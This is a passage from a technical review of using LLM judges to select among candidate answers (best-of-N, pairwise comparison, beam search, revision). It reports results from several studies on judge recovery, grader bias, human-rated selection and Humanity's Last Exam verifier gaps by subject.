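In the joint normal model used earlier to predict the gain from best-of-N, a perfect judge has a within-prompt correlation of 1. Recovery therefore equals the judge's within-prompt correlation for any number of candidates. The results of Landesberg's comparison of five judges on 500 of the prompts are close to this prediction.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tie rate | Recovery |
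|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

Newer models have since replaced all five judges. The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. The overall correlation also ranked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini in the same order as recovery did. The within-prompt correlation reversed them, so neither correlation can fully replace measuring recovery.

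Landesberg also estimated what a judge needs to reach a given recovery in best-of-4 on this kind of data.

| Target recovery | Within-prompt correlation needed | Pairs ranked correctly, counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.17 | 54% |
| 50% | 0.42 | 60% |
| 75% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 90% | 0.92 | 76% |

Landesberg concludes from this that selection starts to be worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. The thresholds are rough even for the data they come from. The main judge had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered 21%, although by the table 0.17 should be enough for 25%. The thresholds also transfer poorly to other data. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the correlation was 0.63 and the recovery was 87%, while on HelpSteer2, a set of rated responses with two candidates per prompt, the correlation was 0.62 and the recovery was 50%.

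Rescaling a weak judge's scores doesn't help it choose better answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses a small set of trusted labels to convert a judge's scores into estimates of true quality, so that developers can compare the average quality of whole systems. The simplest version never reverses the order of two scores, so it can't move a better candidate above a worse one. When Landesberg applied it to the five judges, overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery stayed the same. A version that also used response length raised recovery by 2.6 points because it broke ties, but the judges then ranked fewer of the untied pairs correctly.

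### Separate scores or direct comparisons

If a judge gives tied scores to responses it can tell apart, asking it which of two responses is better should help. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs, with the same model judging each pair both ways.

| Choosing between two responses | Tie rate | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

On pairs where the separate scores tied but the labels rated one response higher, the judge nearly always picked one when it compared the two directly, and it was right 78.5% of the time. The main problem was probably that the judge gave most responses one of the same few scores, not that too few scores were available. In a simulation, limiting a judge to 20 values reduced recovery by only 3 points. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated by 500 easy pairs that included a deliberately bad response.

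Direct comparison lost its advantage over individual scoring when the judge had to choose among four candidates. Comparing every pair took six calls per prompt and more than twice as many tokens as scoring each candidate, which took four calls.

| Choosing among four responses | Separate scores | All six comparisons | Comparisons limited to the same token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
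| GPT-5, 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The figures are recovery rates from small samples, and a larger test suggested the opposite. On 3,741 prompts, combining whatever comparisons were available raised recovery in best-of-4 from 20.7% to 51.3%. But almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons, so Landesberg treats that result as exploratory. Developers can't safely assume that either format works better, but they can test both on the same labeled candidates.

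Scoring each response several times and averaging the scores also reduces ties. On 500 prompts, using five scores per response cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, because averaging reduces noise but doesn't remove the judge's bias. Rescoring only the top two candidates when their scores were close gave 51.0% accuracy with fewer than 8 judge calls per prompt instead of 20.

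The spread between repeated scores also helped identify prompts where a better judge would improve the result. Both this spread and the width of a confidence interval that the judge gave with its score had a correlation of 0.26 with the quality lost by trusting the judge. The gap between the top two scores had almost no correlation with the loss, because it was nearly always zero. Using the reference labels for the quarter of prompts with the widest intervals gave 26% of the benefit of choosing the prompts perfectly.

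### Where the reference labels come from

Recovery is less meaningful when the labels used to calculate it are inaccurate, and the accuracy of the labels in the main study is uncertain. Landesberg took them from an earlier data release without checking them against human votes, and acknowledges that they are proxies for true quality. Landesberg and Narayan describe what appears to be the same data, with 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five kinds of response. They report that GPT-5 produced the reference labels and that GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model, was the judge.

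The later paper names GPT-5 as the judge. If both accounts are right, the main result compares GPT-5 with itself, and a correlation of 0.47 is surprisingly low. The later paper also gives the judge's temperature as 0 (temperature controls how random the output is), but Landesberg and Narayan report that this setting was not available for GPT-5. The scores in the main study may have come from GPT-4.1-nano, which would also help explain why GPT-5 recovered 79.8% in the small best-of-4 test and only 21.0% in the main one.

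The arithmetic of between-prompt and within-prompt agreement holds whichever model is the judge. But the 21% shouldn't be read as measuring GPT-5's ability, or how well any judge finds the response people would prefer. GPT-5.2 may also lead the five-judge comparison partly because it agrees with a closely related model.

Using one model as both judge and source of labels would hide any preference it has for its own work. Landesberg and Narayan found such a preference using unit tests: GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs by 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1, even after they had calibrated its scores.

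### From pairs to sets

Many benchmarks have a judge compare two answers, but a best-of-N judge has to pick the best of a whole set. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested judges on both tasks, using output from deep research agents, which search for sources over many steps and write a long report. They took 472 records of an agent's work or its final report and planted one error in a copy of each, such as an invented finding or a citation that doesn't support its claim. Two people checked that each copy contained the intended error and that the original didn't.

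A judge was correct only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The best results were 45.7% for errors in reasoning, 54.5% for errors in using tools and 47.5% for errors in reports. These results are poor, but even those below 50% are not worse than chance, because ties count as failures. Two of the 14 models scored 0% on reasoning errors, which is what a judge would get by giving both versions the same score every time.

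Accuracy fell further when the judge had to pick the original from a set that also held four to seven flawed versions. It fell most for records of the agent's steps, which are long, and less for final reports. Some of this drop is unavoidable because the judge has to prefer the original to every flawed version. A judge that prefers the original to any one flawed version 80% of the time would prefer it to all of five flawed versions only 33% of the time if its errors were independent. The true figure would probably lie between 33% and 80%, since an original with a high score beats all the flawed versions at once. Accuracy on pairs therefore overstates how often a judge will find the best answer in a larger set.

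The judge's accuracy also depends on which part of the answer it scores. GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning errors rose from 37.1% to 55.7% when Wang and colleagues had it score only the step containing the planted error, along with the steps before it. In real use, nobody knows in advance which step contains the error, so the judge would have to score every step.

### When an LLM may stand in for people

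The audit's second step is expensive on open-ended tasks, where trustworthy labels usually mean human ratings. Developers may want an LLM to act as the grader and supply the labels instead. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether this is justified. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 examples that they have all rated.

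Suppose three experts and an LLM have each rated 100 answers. The test sets the first expert aside and checks, for each answer, whether that expert or the LLM came closer to the other two experts, with ties counting for both. Say the LLM was at least as close on 78 answers and the expert on 85. The expert leads by 7 percentage points, but the test gives the LLM an allowance because its ratings cost less. The recommended allowance is 20 points against experts, 15 against trained raters and 10 against crowd workers. The LLM wins against an expert if a significance test shows that the expert's lead is reliably smaller than the allowance. It wins here, provided that it does about as well against the other two experts. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

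With an allowance of 20 points, the LLM can therefore pass even if it is clearly worse than an expert. Anyone using the labels to measure small differences between selectors may want a smaller allowance.

Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, none passed on MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot conversations, or on SummEval, where they rated summaries. With four rated examples added, two of the models passed on SummEval. The models, which include GPT-4o, are now old, so the method matters more than the scores.

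The original test requires the same people to rate every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the LLM's rating, and measures how much agreement within the group changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. For example, if human agreement is 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, agreement must stay above 0.45 after the replacement. About 100 items are often enough for the test.

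Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets. The LLMs passed in 35.3% of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 47.3% when each used the prompting method that suited it best. Whether an LLM passed depended mainly on the task. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that people don't share enough of a standard for an LLM to match. The physics essays that five markers could barely agree on would probably not qualify.

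Neither test guarantees that an LLM can rank candidates for the same prompt. If the items are answers to many different prompts, an LLM can agree with people largely by recognizing which prompts got poor answers, as the judge did in Landesberg's study. A developer can avoid this by having people and the LLM compare pairs of answers that the system under test gave to the same prompt.

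## What judge-guided selection has done in open-ended tasks

Several experiments have found larger gains from LLM judges on open-ended tasks than in mathematics or code, which is evidence against the idea that judges help only where a selector can check the answers. In most of these experiments another LLM graded the outputs, and the few tests that relied on human judgments gave more mixed results.

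### The same judges on mathematics, code and instructions

In JETTS, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, the same LLM judges worked on instruction following, mathematics and code, which allows a direct comparison across the three. Each judge chose between the model's greedy answer and nine random samples. Compared with always returning the greedy answer, the judges helped most on instruction following and less on mathematics, and they mostly made results worse on code.

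On HumanEval+, Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answers were right 63% of the time, and the judges' picks were right 54% to 68% of the time, depending on the judge. This mixed result is less surprising given that the judges could read the programs but not run them. On grade-school math problems, the best judge raised the same model's accuracy from 85.7% to 93.7%. A majority vote reached 90.8% without a judge, and no judge reliably beat the vote on mathematics.

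In mathematics, judges about a tenth of the generator's size made results worse on average, while judges that were larger relative to the generator helped. The average effect was positive at every judge size on instruction-following tasks and negative at every size on code.

Of the two instruction-following datasets, judges helped only on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo grades the responses. They didn't help on IFEval, where a program checks whether the response meets exact requirements such as a word limit. One possible reason is that the judges and GPT-4 Turbo favor the same features, whether or not these make the answers better. A shared bias toward long answers can't fully explain the AlpacaEval gain, though, because it remained after a correction for length. Another possibility is that LLM judges are bad at counting words, which would hurt them on IFEval.

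The judges' training probably also contributed to the differences between tasks. Overall, the answers selected by an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to act as a judge, were about as good as the greedy answer. Models of similar size trained specifically as judges did much better than it on instruction following and often worse on code. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking of tasks may not hold for current models. In Hu's 2026 experiment, for example, both LLM judges improved results on programming problems.

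JETTS also tested beam search on mathematics and code. The best judge achieved 14% of the possible improvement over the greedy answer, while a much smaller reward model, trained to score individual steps in mathematics, achieved 20%. On code, only large judges produced any gain.

Revision did worse. A judge criticized the greedy answer, the model revised it up to nine times, and the judge chose among the versions. Revision counted as useful only if it beat both the greedy answer and the judge's pick from ten separate answers, and no judge achieved this in any of the three domains. The shortfall was largest on instructions, at up to 10%, partly because picking from separate answers worked best there, which made it harder to beat. Zhou and colleagues read over 100 revisions and found that judges often praised wrong answers for being easy to follow. The judges also criticized minor style issues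 in correct answers, which sometimes led the model to replace them with wrong ones.

### Open-ended prompts, mathematics and translation in seven languages

*When Life Gives You Samples* (Khairi, D'souza and colleagues, 2025) compared open-ended prompts with grade-school mathematics and translation. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Aya Expanse and Qwen3, wrote five answers to each prompt, including one produced by greedy decoding. In one selection method, a much larger LLM, Command A, wrote a checklist for the prompt, compared all five answers in a single call and picked the best. In another, a reward model scored each answer separately.

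The table shows the average gain over the greedy answer in languages other than English.

| Task and measure | Checklist judge, Aya | Checklist judge, Qwen3 | Reward model, Aya | Reward model, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended prompts, win rate | +17.3 | +8.3 | +16.3 | +5.9 |
| Mathematics, accuracy | +6.2 | +2.2 | +9.6 | +3.7 |
| Translation, quality score | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.4 |

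Selection therefore brought an average gain on all three tasks. The number is largest for the open-ended task, but the units differ. The win-rate gain appears to be the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4o preferred the selected answer minus the percentage on which it preferred the greedy one. If selection made every answer very slightly better, the win-rate gain could be close to 100, while accuracy in mathematics might not change.

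The open-ended prompts also seem to have left more room for improvement. For Aya in languages other than English, the best of five answers scored 56% higher than the greedy answer on open-ended prompts, 19% higher in mathematics and 6% higher in translation. A reward model supplied the open-ended scores, so part of the 56% is probably error in the highest score. Still, five answers to an open question plausibly differ more in quality than five translations of a sentence, so choosing the best one would help more.

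Results for single languages were much less certain. With slightly different sampling, Aya's gain on open-ended tasks from the checklist judge ranged from 2 points in Russian to 24 in Spanish, with a standard error of about 6 in each language. Selecting with a judge that compared answers in pairs led to a 5-point loss in Russian, within the margin of error.

One method had the judge compare each candidate with the other candidates and with extra answers in another language, usually English. This helped on open-ended prompts but lowered Aya's translation scores in all six target languages, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. Five of those losses were statistically significant. When the sampling method excluded unlikely words, the average score rose by 0.2 points instead of falling.

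Command A is far larger than the two models whose answers it judged, so it might have drawn on its own knowledge of the right answer. To test this, Khairi and colleagues had it choose among its own answers to the open-ended prompts. The checklist method still gained 6.0 points in English and 10.7 in other languages, so a stronger judge wasn't necessary for a gain. GPT-4o again did the grading.

### When the judge has the grader's rubric

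The strongest evidence against the simple claim comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used 200 medical and 200 scientific questions, each with its own rubric. Two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote up to 40 answers to each question. One of two larger LLMs, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B, then scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the system returned the highest-scoring one. Another LLM, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the returned answer.

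On questions that no program can check, the selected answer scored higher than a single answer in all 32 combinations of model, judge, subject and number of candidates. The gains were large, averaging 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 with 40, and they didn't level off.

The main reservation, noted earlier, is that the judge was given the grader's rubric. The judge gave one overall score and the grader scored each criterion separately, but both assessed the same content.

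A shared rubric would explain why the gain kept growing. In the joint normal model, going from 4 to 40 candidates should multiply the gain by 2.1 if the correlation between the judge's and the grader's scores stays the same. The measured factor was 2.2. The results show no sign of overoptimization against this grader, but the rubric may omit things that patients or scientists care about, and selection could have made those worse without affecting the score.

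The experiment therefore shows that an LLM can pick out answers that meet a given list of criteria. Zhang and colleagues didn't test how well the same judge would choose without the list. A user with good criteria for each question, such as a hospital with a standard protocol, could expect some of this gain. For other users, the figures are better read as an upper limit.

Another reservation is that no person graded the answers. The gains are unlikely to come from GPT-OSS models favoring one another's judgments, since the judge from the other family, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did better than GPT-OSS-20B in every matched test of revision and beam search. But the two families could still share preferences that people don't have.

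Revision depended less on the rubric. The judge read the rubric and the model's answer, then chose one to three pieces of general advice from a list of eight, such as checking facts or covering every part of the question. A separate call without the rubric turned this advice into specific feedback, and the model revised its answer once. Scores rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

Revision failed in JETTS, but the tests differed in two ways. Zhang and colleagues compared revision only with the original answer, while JETTS also compared it with selection from ten answers. The judges in Zhang and colleagues' test were also much larger than the models that used their feedback. A judge with 30 billion parameters can identify factual errors in the answers of a model with 1.5 billion, so some of the gain may come from the judge's knowledge of medicine or science.

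Beam search was the least reliable of the three methods, even though the judge had the rubric. The table shows the grader's average scores, with the number of continuations written at each step and the number kept.

| Subject and model | Single answer | Judge | 4 written, 1 kept | 8 written, 2 kept | 20 written, 5 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.5 | GPT-OSS-20B | 37.6 | 40.2 | 46.3 |
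| | | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.5 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Science, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1 | GPT-OSS-20B | 40.5 | 45.4 | 51.0 |
| | | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 45.7 | 49.1 | 54.8 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.4 | GPT-OSS-20B | 30.7 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| | | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 38.1 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | 52.2 | GPT-OSS-20B | 46.4 | 55.6 | 60.4 |
| | | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 53.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 |

For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, every version of beam search did worse than a single answer, by up to 14.6 points. The smallest search with GPT-OSS-20B also did worse than a single answer on medicine, by 5.8 points. Best-of-N improved the same model's answers to the same questions, so the losses come from judging unfinished answers or from the search procedure itself. One possible cause is the search's 30-line limit, which would cut off a long answer.

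### Predicting how people will disagree

In some tasks, people disagree for good reasons, and the system has to predict the disagreement. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (Ruiz, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used four such datasets from the Learning With Disagreements competition. In one dataset, four or six people rated how sarcastic a reply was on a scale from 1 to 6, and the model had to predict what share of them gave each rating.

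Qwen3-32B made ten predictions for each item and wrote out the reasoning behind each. An LLM judge marked every step as great, okay or bad, and the system returned the prediction with the largest share of great steps. For the sarcasm and paraphrase datasets, the error is the average distance ratings would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. If half the people answer 2 and half answer 4, predicting that everyone will answer 3 gives an error of 1. The other two datasets use a similar measure.

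| Dataset | One prediction | Judge's pick from ten | Average of ten | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrase | 1.96 | 1.93 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Irony | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Selecting with the judge brought essentially no gain, although the best of the ten predictions was much better than a typical one. The judge recovered between −2% and 4% of the possible improvement, whereas averaging the ten predictions recovered 13% to 27%. Averaging works because errors in different directions partly cancel out.

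The results were similar when the model had to predict each person's rating separately. On irony, the error rate was 43% with one prediction, 42% with the judge's pick and 40% with a majority vote. These figures are for the better of two judges. On irony, the picks of the other judge, a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, were worse than a single prediction in both versions of the task.

No selector is likely to capture all of the headroom in these datasets. When only four people have rated an item, chance partly determines their ratings, and therefore which of the ten predictions comes closest to them.

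To check that their method worked at all, Ruiz and colleagues tried it on two sets of competition mathematics problems. With ten samples and the better judge, the rate of correct answers rose by 14% on one set and 18% on the other. They left out problems the model always solved, so the gain on the complete sets would be smaller. The contrast is still clear and supports the claim that judges help more when they can follow a calculation.

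Ruiz and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' training. Qwen3's training rewarded precise reasoning about mathematics and code, and its reasoning about disagreement was vaguer and much shorter. They argue that the method could work on these tasks with better training. But there may also be a limit to what the judge can learn from the reasoning, because a sensible account of why some readers would find a reply sarcastic doesn't establish whether 30% or 60% of readers will.

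### When the selector and the grader share a taste

The LeWiDi results depended on human ratings, whereas an LLM graded most of the experiments that found large gains on open-ended tasks. If the selector and the grader share biases unrelated to quality, the selector picks answers that the grader scores highly, and the score rises whether or not the answers are better.

Suppose that quality and style vary independently among the candidates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the grader's score is quality plus style. Three selectors each choose from eight candidates, using scores that also contain random noise with a variance of 1.

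| What the selector responds to | Gain in quality | Gain in style | Gain the grader reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Style only | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both equally | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.64 |

This grader gives the first two selectors the same score, although the second has not improved quality. The third scores highest but improves quality less than the first. More candidates would multiply every positive gain by the same factor, so a score that keeps rising with N doesn't rule out circular grading. If the preferred style tended to go with lower quality, the answers could get worse while the reported score went up.

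Khairi and colleagues found that the measured gains from selection can depend heavily on the grader. When the same reward model selected the answers and graded them, scores rose smoothly up to 40 candidates in every language shown. With GPT-4o as the grader, the gains were uneven as the number of candidates grew, and some became losses. GPT-4o wasn't fully independent of the reward model either, because the reward model had been trained on data in which GPT-4o judged how much better one answer was than another.

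Shared taste among LLMs is a realistic concern in creative writing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares blind human and LLM ratings of stories by people and by LLMs. The LLM's scores differed significantly from the human scores on all 11 aspects of creativity, and the LLM strongly preferred the machine-written stories. In best-of-N, an LLM writes all the candidates, so this preference can't directly affect the choice. But a judge that favors typical LLM prose may choose the most typical candidate, and a grader with the same preference would reward that choice.

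Using a grader from another company doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since LLMs from different companies can favor the same kinds of answers. In open-ended tasks, the best protection is to have people grade the results without knowing which answer the judge chose.

### Selection that people have rated

Very few studies test judge-guided selection in open-ended tasks. The clearest example is *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), which had nine professional writers rate the results. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B wrote 100 short pieces of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same models trained to edit then wrote 20 revisions of each piece, and a selector chose one. Three of the writers ranked the chosen revision, a random revision and the first draft.

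| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Revision chosen by the selector | 1.58 |
| Random revision | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

People did find a real gain here, and most of the improvement over the first draft came from choosing among revisions rather than from revising itself. The comparison with a randomly chosen revision may understate the selector's contribution, because the pool already excluded any revision the selector had scored below the first draft.

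The selector's choices were also more reliable when its scores were further apart. When two versions were within half a point of each other on its 10-point scale, a writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time. When they were more than three points apart, this rose to 80%. A system could therefore keep the first draft unless a revision beat its score by a set margin.

The selector, however, was a small model trained on edits that professionally trained writers had made to LLM text, not a prompted LLM judge. Its training therefore reflected the preferences of people much like those who rated the results. It agreed with ordinary users' votes between chatbot responses only 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, so a selector trained on one group's preferences may not help another group.

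Prompted LLMs did much worse than the trained selector on the same study's benchmark, which consists mainly of pairs of texts with an expert preference. The trained selector agreed with the recorded preference in 74.3% of pairs, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4o, 51.7% for OpenAI's o1 and 64.3% for its successor o3. Much of the difference came from pairs with one text by a human and one by an LLM. In one set of such pairs, GPT-4o agreed in only 7.5%. When people had written both texts, o1 and o3 agreed in 67% to 69% of pairs. These models are now old, and the improvement from o1 to o3 suggests that current ones may do better.

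*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well LLM judges predict readers' preferences, using pairs of human-written stories from Reddit in which one story had clearly more upvotes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the prompted judges, picked the more popular story 73% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for small open models. Reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%. Asking one kind of trained model to reason before answering lowered its accuracy to 72%.

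Fein and colleagues also tested selection on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and a trained reward model ranked them. For each prompt, 10 to 13 of 46 crowd workers compared the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one. The workers tended to agree with the reward model, so its scores at least partly reflected readers' preferences. But the test doesn't measure the gain from selection, because a system without a selector would return an ordinary story, not the worst of 64. If the scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of 64 are about 4.7 standard deviations apart, twice the distance between the best and the mean.

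For research ideas, the evidence is only indirect. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), an LLM and a person each chose the best ideas from those an LLM had generated. Only 17 of the person's 49 choices were also among the LLM's top choices. The two had different standards, but we can't tell from the overlap alone whose choices were better.

There seems to be no comparable study of advice. None of these experiments shows that people prefer a prompted LLM judge's pick to a random candidate or a greedy answer. The human-rated gain in writing came from a selector trained for that purpose, and the large gains with prompted judges were on tests that an LLM graded.

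## Reading results by subject on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, but comparing results across its subjects is a weak test of the common view that LLM judges help most on checkable tasks. Its humanities questions have fixed answers too, and its subjects differ in several ways unrelated to judges. Even if judges raised scores in mathematics and lowered them in the humanities, checkability might not be the reason.

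### What the benchmark contains

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, a set of 2,500 questions written by specialists and selected because the leading models of the time had failed them. About 41% of the questions are in mathematics, 11% in biology and medicine, 10% in computer science and AI, 9% in physics, 9% in the humanities and social sciences, 7% in chemistry, 4% in engineering and 9% in other subjects.

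About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice. The rest ask for a short answer, such as a number, a formula or a name. An LLM grader decides whether each short answer means the same as the answer key, so "50%" and "0.5" can both be marked correct.

The best model in the original paper scored 8%. In *PoTRE*, Kankariya and Arık (2026) later reported 58.4% for a system that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro and a search engine. Most of the models in the experiments below scored between 10% and 60%.

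Every question on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has one intended answer, including those in the humanities, but questions differ in whether a selector without the answer key can check a candidate answer. One mathematics question asks how many ways five squares of non-negative whole numbers can add up to 2,024, and a short program can count them. To check an answer to the humanities question "Who was Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology?", a judge has to know the family tree or look it up.

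A question's subject is only a rough guide to how checkable its answer is. Some mathematics questions depend on a specialized theorem that the judge may not know, while some humanities questions, such as those about the syllables of a quoted verse, include most of what a judge needs to check the answer.

### One verifier's verdicts in eight subjects

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) gives the most detailed results by subject. GPT-5.5 answered 513 multiple-choice HLE questions and defended each answer with three to five separate claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the verifier, read only this written case and could accept it, reject it or challenge the weakest claim, for up to 12 rounds. An answer counted as accepted only if the verifier accepted it and GPT-5.5 had never changed it.

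An exchange between two smaller Claude models shows what such a check involves. The question, from another benchmark, was how to design a quick test for a retrovirus. The first model chose the option that starts by copying the virus's RNA into DNA. The second, acting as verifier, objected that modern machines can sequence RNA directly. The first replied that clinical laboratories normally make the DNA copy first, and the verifier accepted this with no evidence beyond the first model's claim.

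On HLE, 59.0% of accepted answers and 31.0% of the others were right, a gap of 27.9 points. The table shows the gap in each subject, with counts calculated from the published percentages and 95% intervals from Newcombe's method, which suits small samples.

| Subject | Accepted answers right | Other answers right | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 46 of 60 | 8 of 29 | +49.1 | +27 to +65 |
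| Chemistry | 7 of 9 | 5 of 17 | +48.4 | +8 to +71 |
| Computer science and AI | 24 of 35 | 10 of 31 | +36.3 | +12 to +55 |
| Other | 9 of 17 | 5 of 27 | +34.4 | +6 to +58 |
| Humanities and social science | 26 of 42 | 14 of 37 | +24.1 | +2 to +43 |
| Biology and medicine | 34 of 68 | 26 of 79 | +17.1 | +1 to +32 |
| Physics | 7 of 21 | 3 of 16 | +14.6 | −15 to +39 |
| Engineering | 5 of 16 | 5 of 9 | −24.3 | −55 to +13 |

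The gap in the humanities is positive and larger than the gaps in biology and physics, and only engineering has a negative gap. The results therefore don't seem to divide between objective and subjective subjects.

Most of the differences between subjects could be due to chance. The gap in mathematics is 25 points larger than in the humanities, but the interval for that difference runs from −4 to +52. After correction for all 28 pairwise comparisons among the eight subjects, only the difference between mathematics and engineering remains significant. Taken individually, six of the eight subjects have gaps whose intervals exclude zero. After correction for eight tests, the gap is still clearly different from zero in mathematics and borderline in computer science.

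The reversal in engineering is not established, because it rests on only 25 questions, though engineering probably does differ from mathematics. If the verdicts were unrelated to correctness, a gap this far below zero would still occur about 22% of the time. Regrading three answers could make the gap positive, for example if two of the five answers that were graded right but not accepted by the verifier were actually wrong, and one accepted answer that was graded wrong was actually right.

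The same counts give the verifier's acceptance rates. In mathematics, it accepted 85% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. In the humanities, it accepted 65% of right answers and 41% of wrong ones. The advantage in mathematics therefore came from accepting more of the right answers, since the verifier accepted wrong ones about equally often in both subjects. In engineering, it accepted 50% of right answers and 73% of wrong ones.

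These figures don't measure how much a system would gain by selecting among candidate answers. GPT-5.5 gave only one answer per question, so a verifier could produce a large gap just by recognizing easy questions, much as Landesberg's judge did with chatbot prompts.

The sample also differs from the full benchmark because it includes only multiple-choice questions. Most of HLE's mathematics questions ask for a short answer, so the sample contains only about 9% of them, compared with about a third of the humanities questions. The mathematics result may not hold for short-answer questions, since a list of options can make checking easier by letting a verifier rule some of them out.

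### Weaker models and other pairings

Sedoc and colleagues also tried two weaker pairs of models on HLE.

| Answering model | Verifier | Accuracy on all questions (%) | Accepted answers right (%) | Other answers right (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.1 | 15.2 | 22.3 | −7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0 | 41.4 | 37.1 | +4.3 |
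| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.6 | 59.0 | 31.0 | +27.9 |

With the weakest pair, accepted answers were right less often than the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged answers on topics it partly recognized and accepted those it couldn't assess at all. That is plausible, but the answering model changed along with the verifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verifier's ability. If each pair answered all 513 questions, the interval would run from about −14 to 0 for the first gap and from about −5 to +13 for the second.

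The ranking of subjects also changes with the models. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4-mini as verifier had a gap of 46 points in chemistry and 10 in physics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Haiku 4.5 had gaps of 25 and 16 points in those subjects. Its largest gap, 35 points, was in biology, which has only 19 questions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and a smaller Gemini verifier, all three gaps were between 7 and 10 points, partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 94% of the questions correctly, which left few errors to find. Readers therefore can't tell from a single table whether a gap reflects how hard the subject is to verify or what that pair of models knows.

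### Selecting among answers on the benchmark

Guan and Du tested their knockout tournament on 300 multiple-choice HLE questions without images. Each of three models generated eight candidate answers per question. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| How the system chose | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 48.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
| Highest reward model score | 43.3 | 11.7 | 12.0 |
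| Most approvals from five aspect judges | 46.3 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| Tournament, general judge | 43.3 | 11.0 | – |
| Tournament, five aspect judges | 49.7 | 15.0 | 14.3 |

The aspect-wise tournament beat majority vote by 1.7 points with Gemini (interval 0.3 to 4.3) and by 3.0 points with GPT-5.2 (interval 1.0 to 5.3). These are small gains for 70 judge calls per question. Gemini's score ranged from 49.0% to 50.3% across redrawn brackets.

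With Gemini's candidates, changing only the judge's instructions turned a loss against majority vote into a gain. In the row for the general judge, the same LLM was simply asked to pick the better solution, five times per match, and it scored 4.7 points below majority vote.

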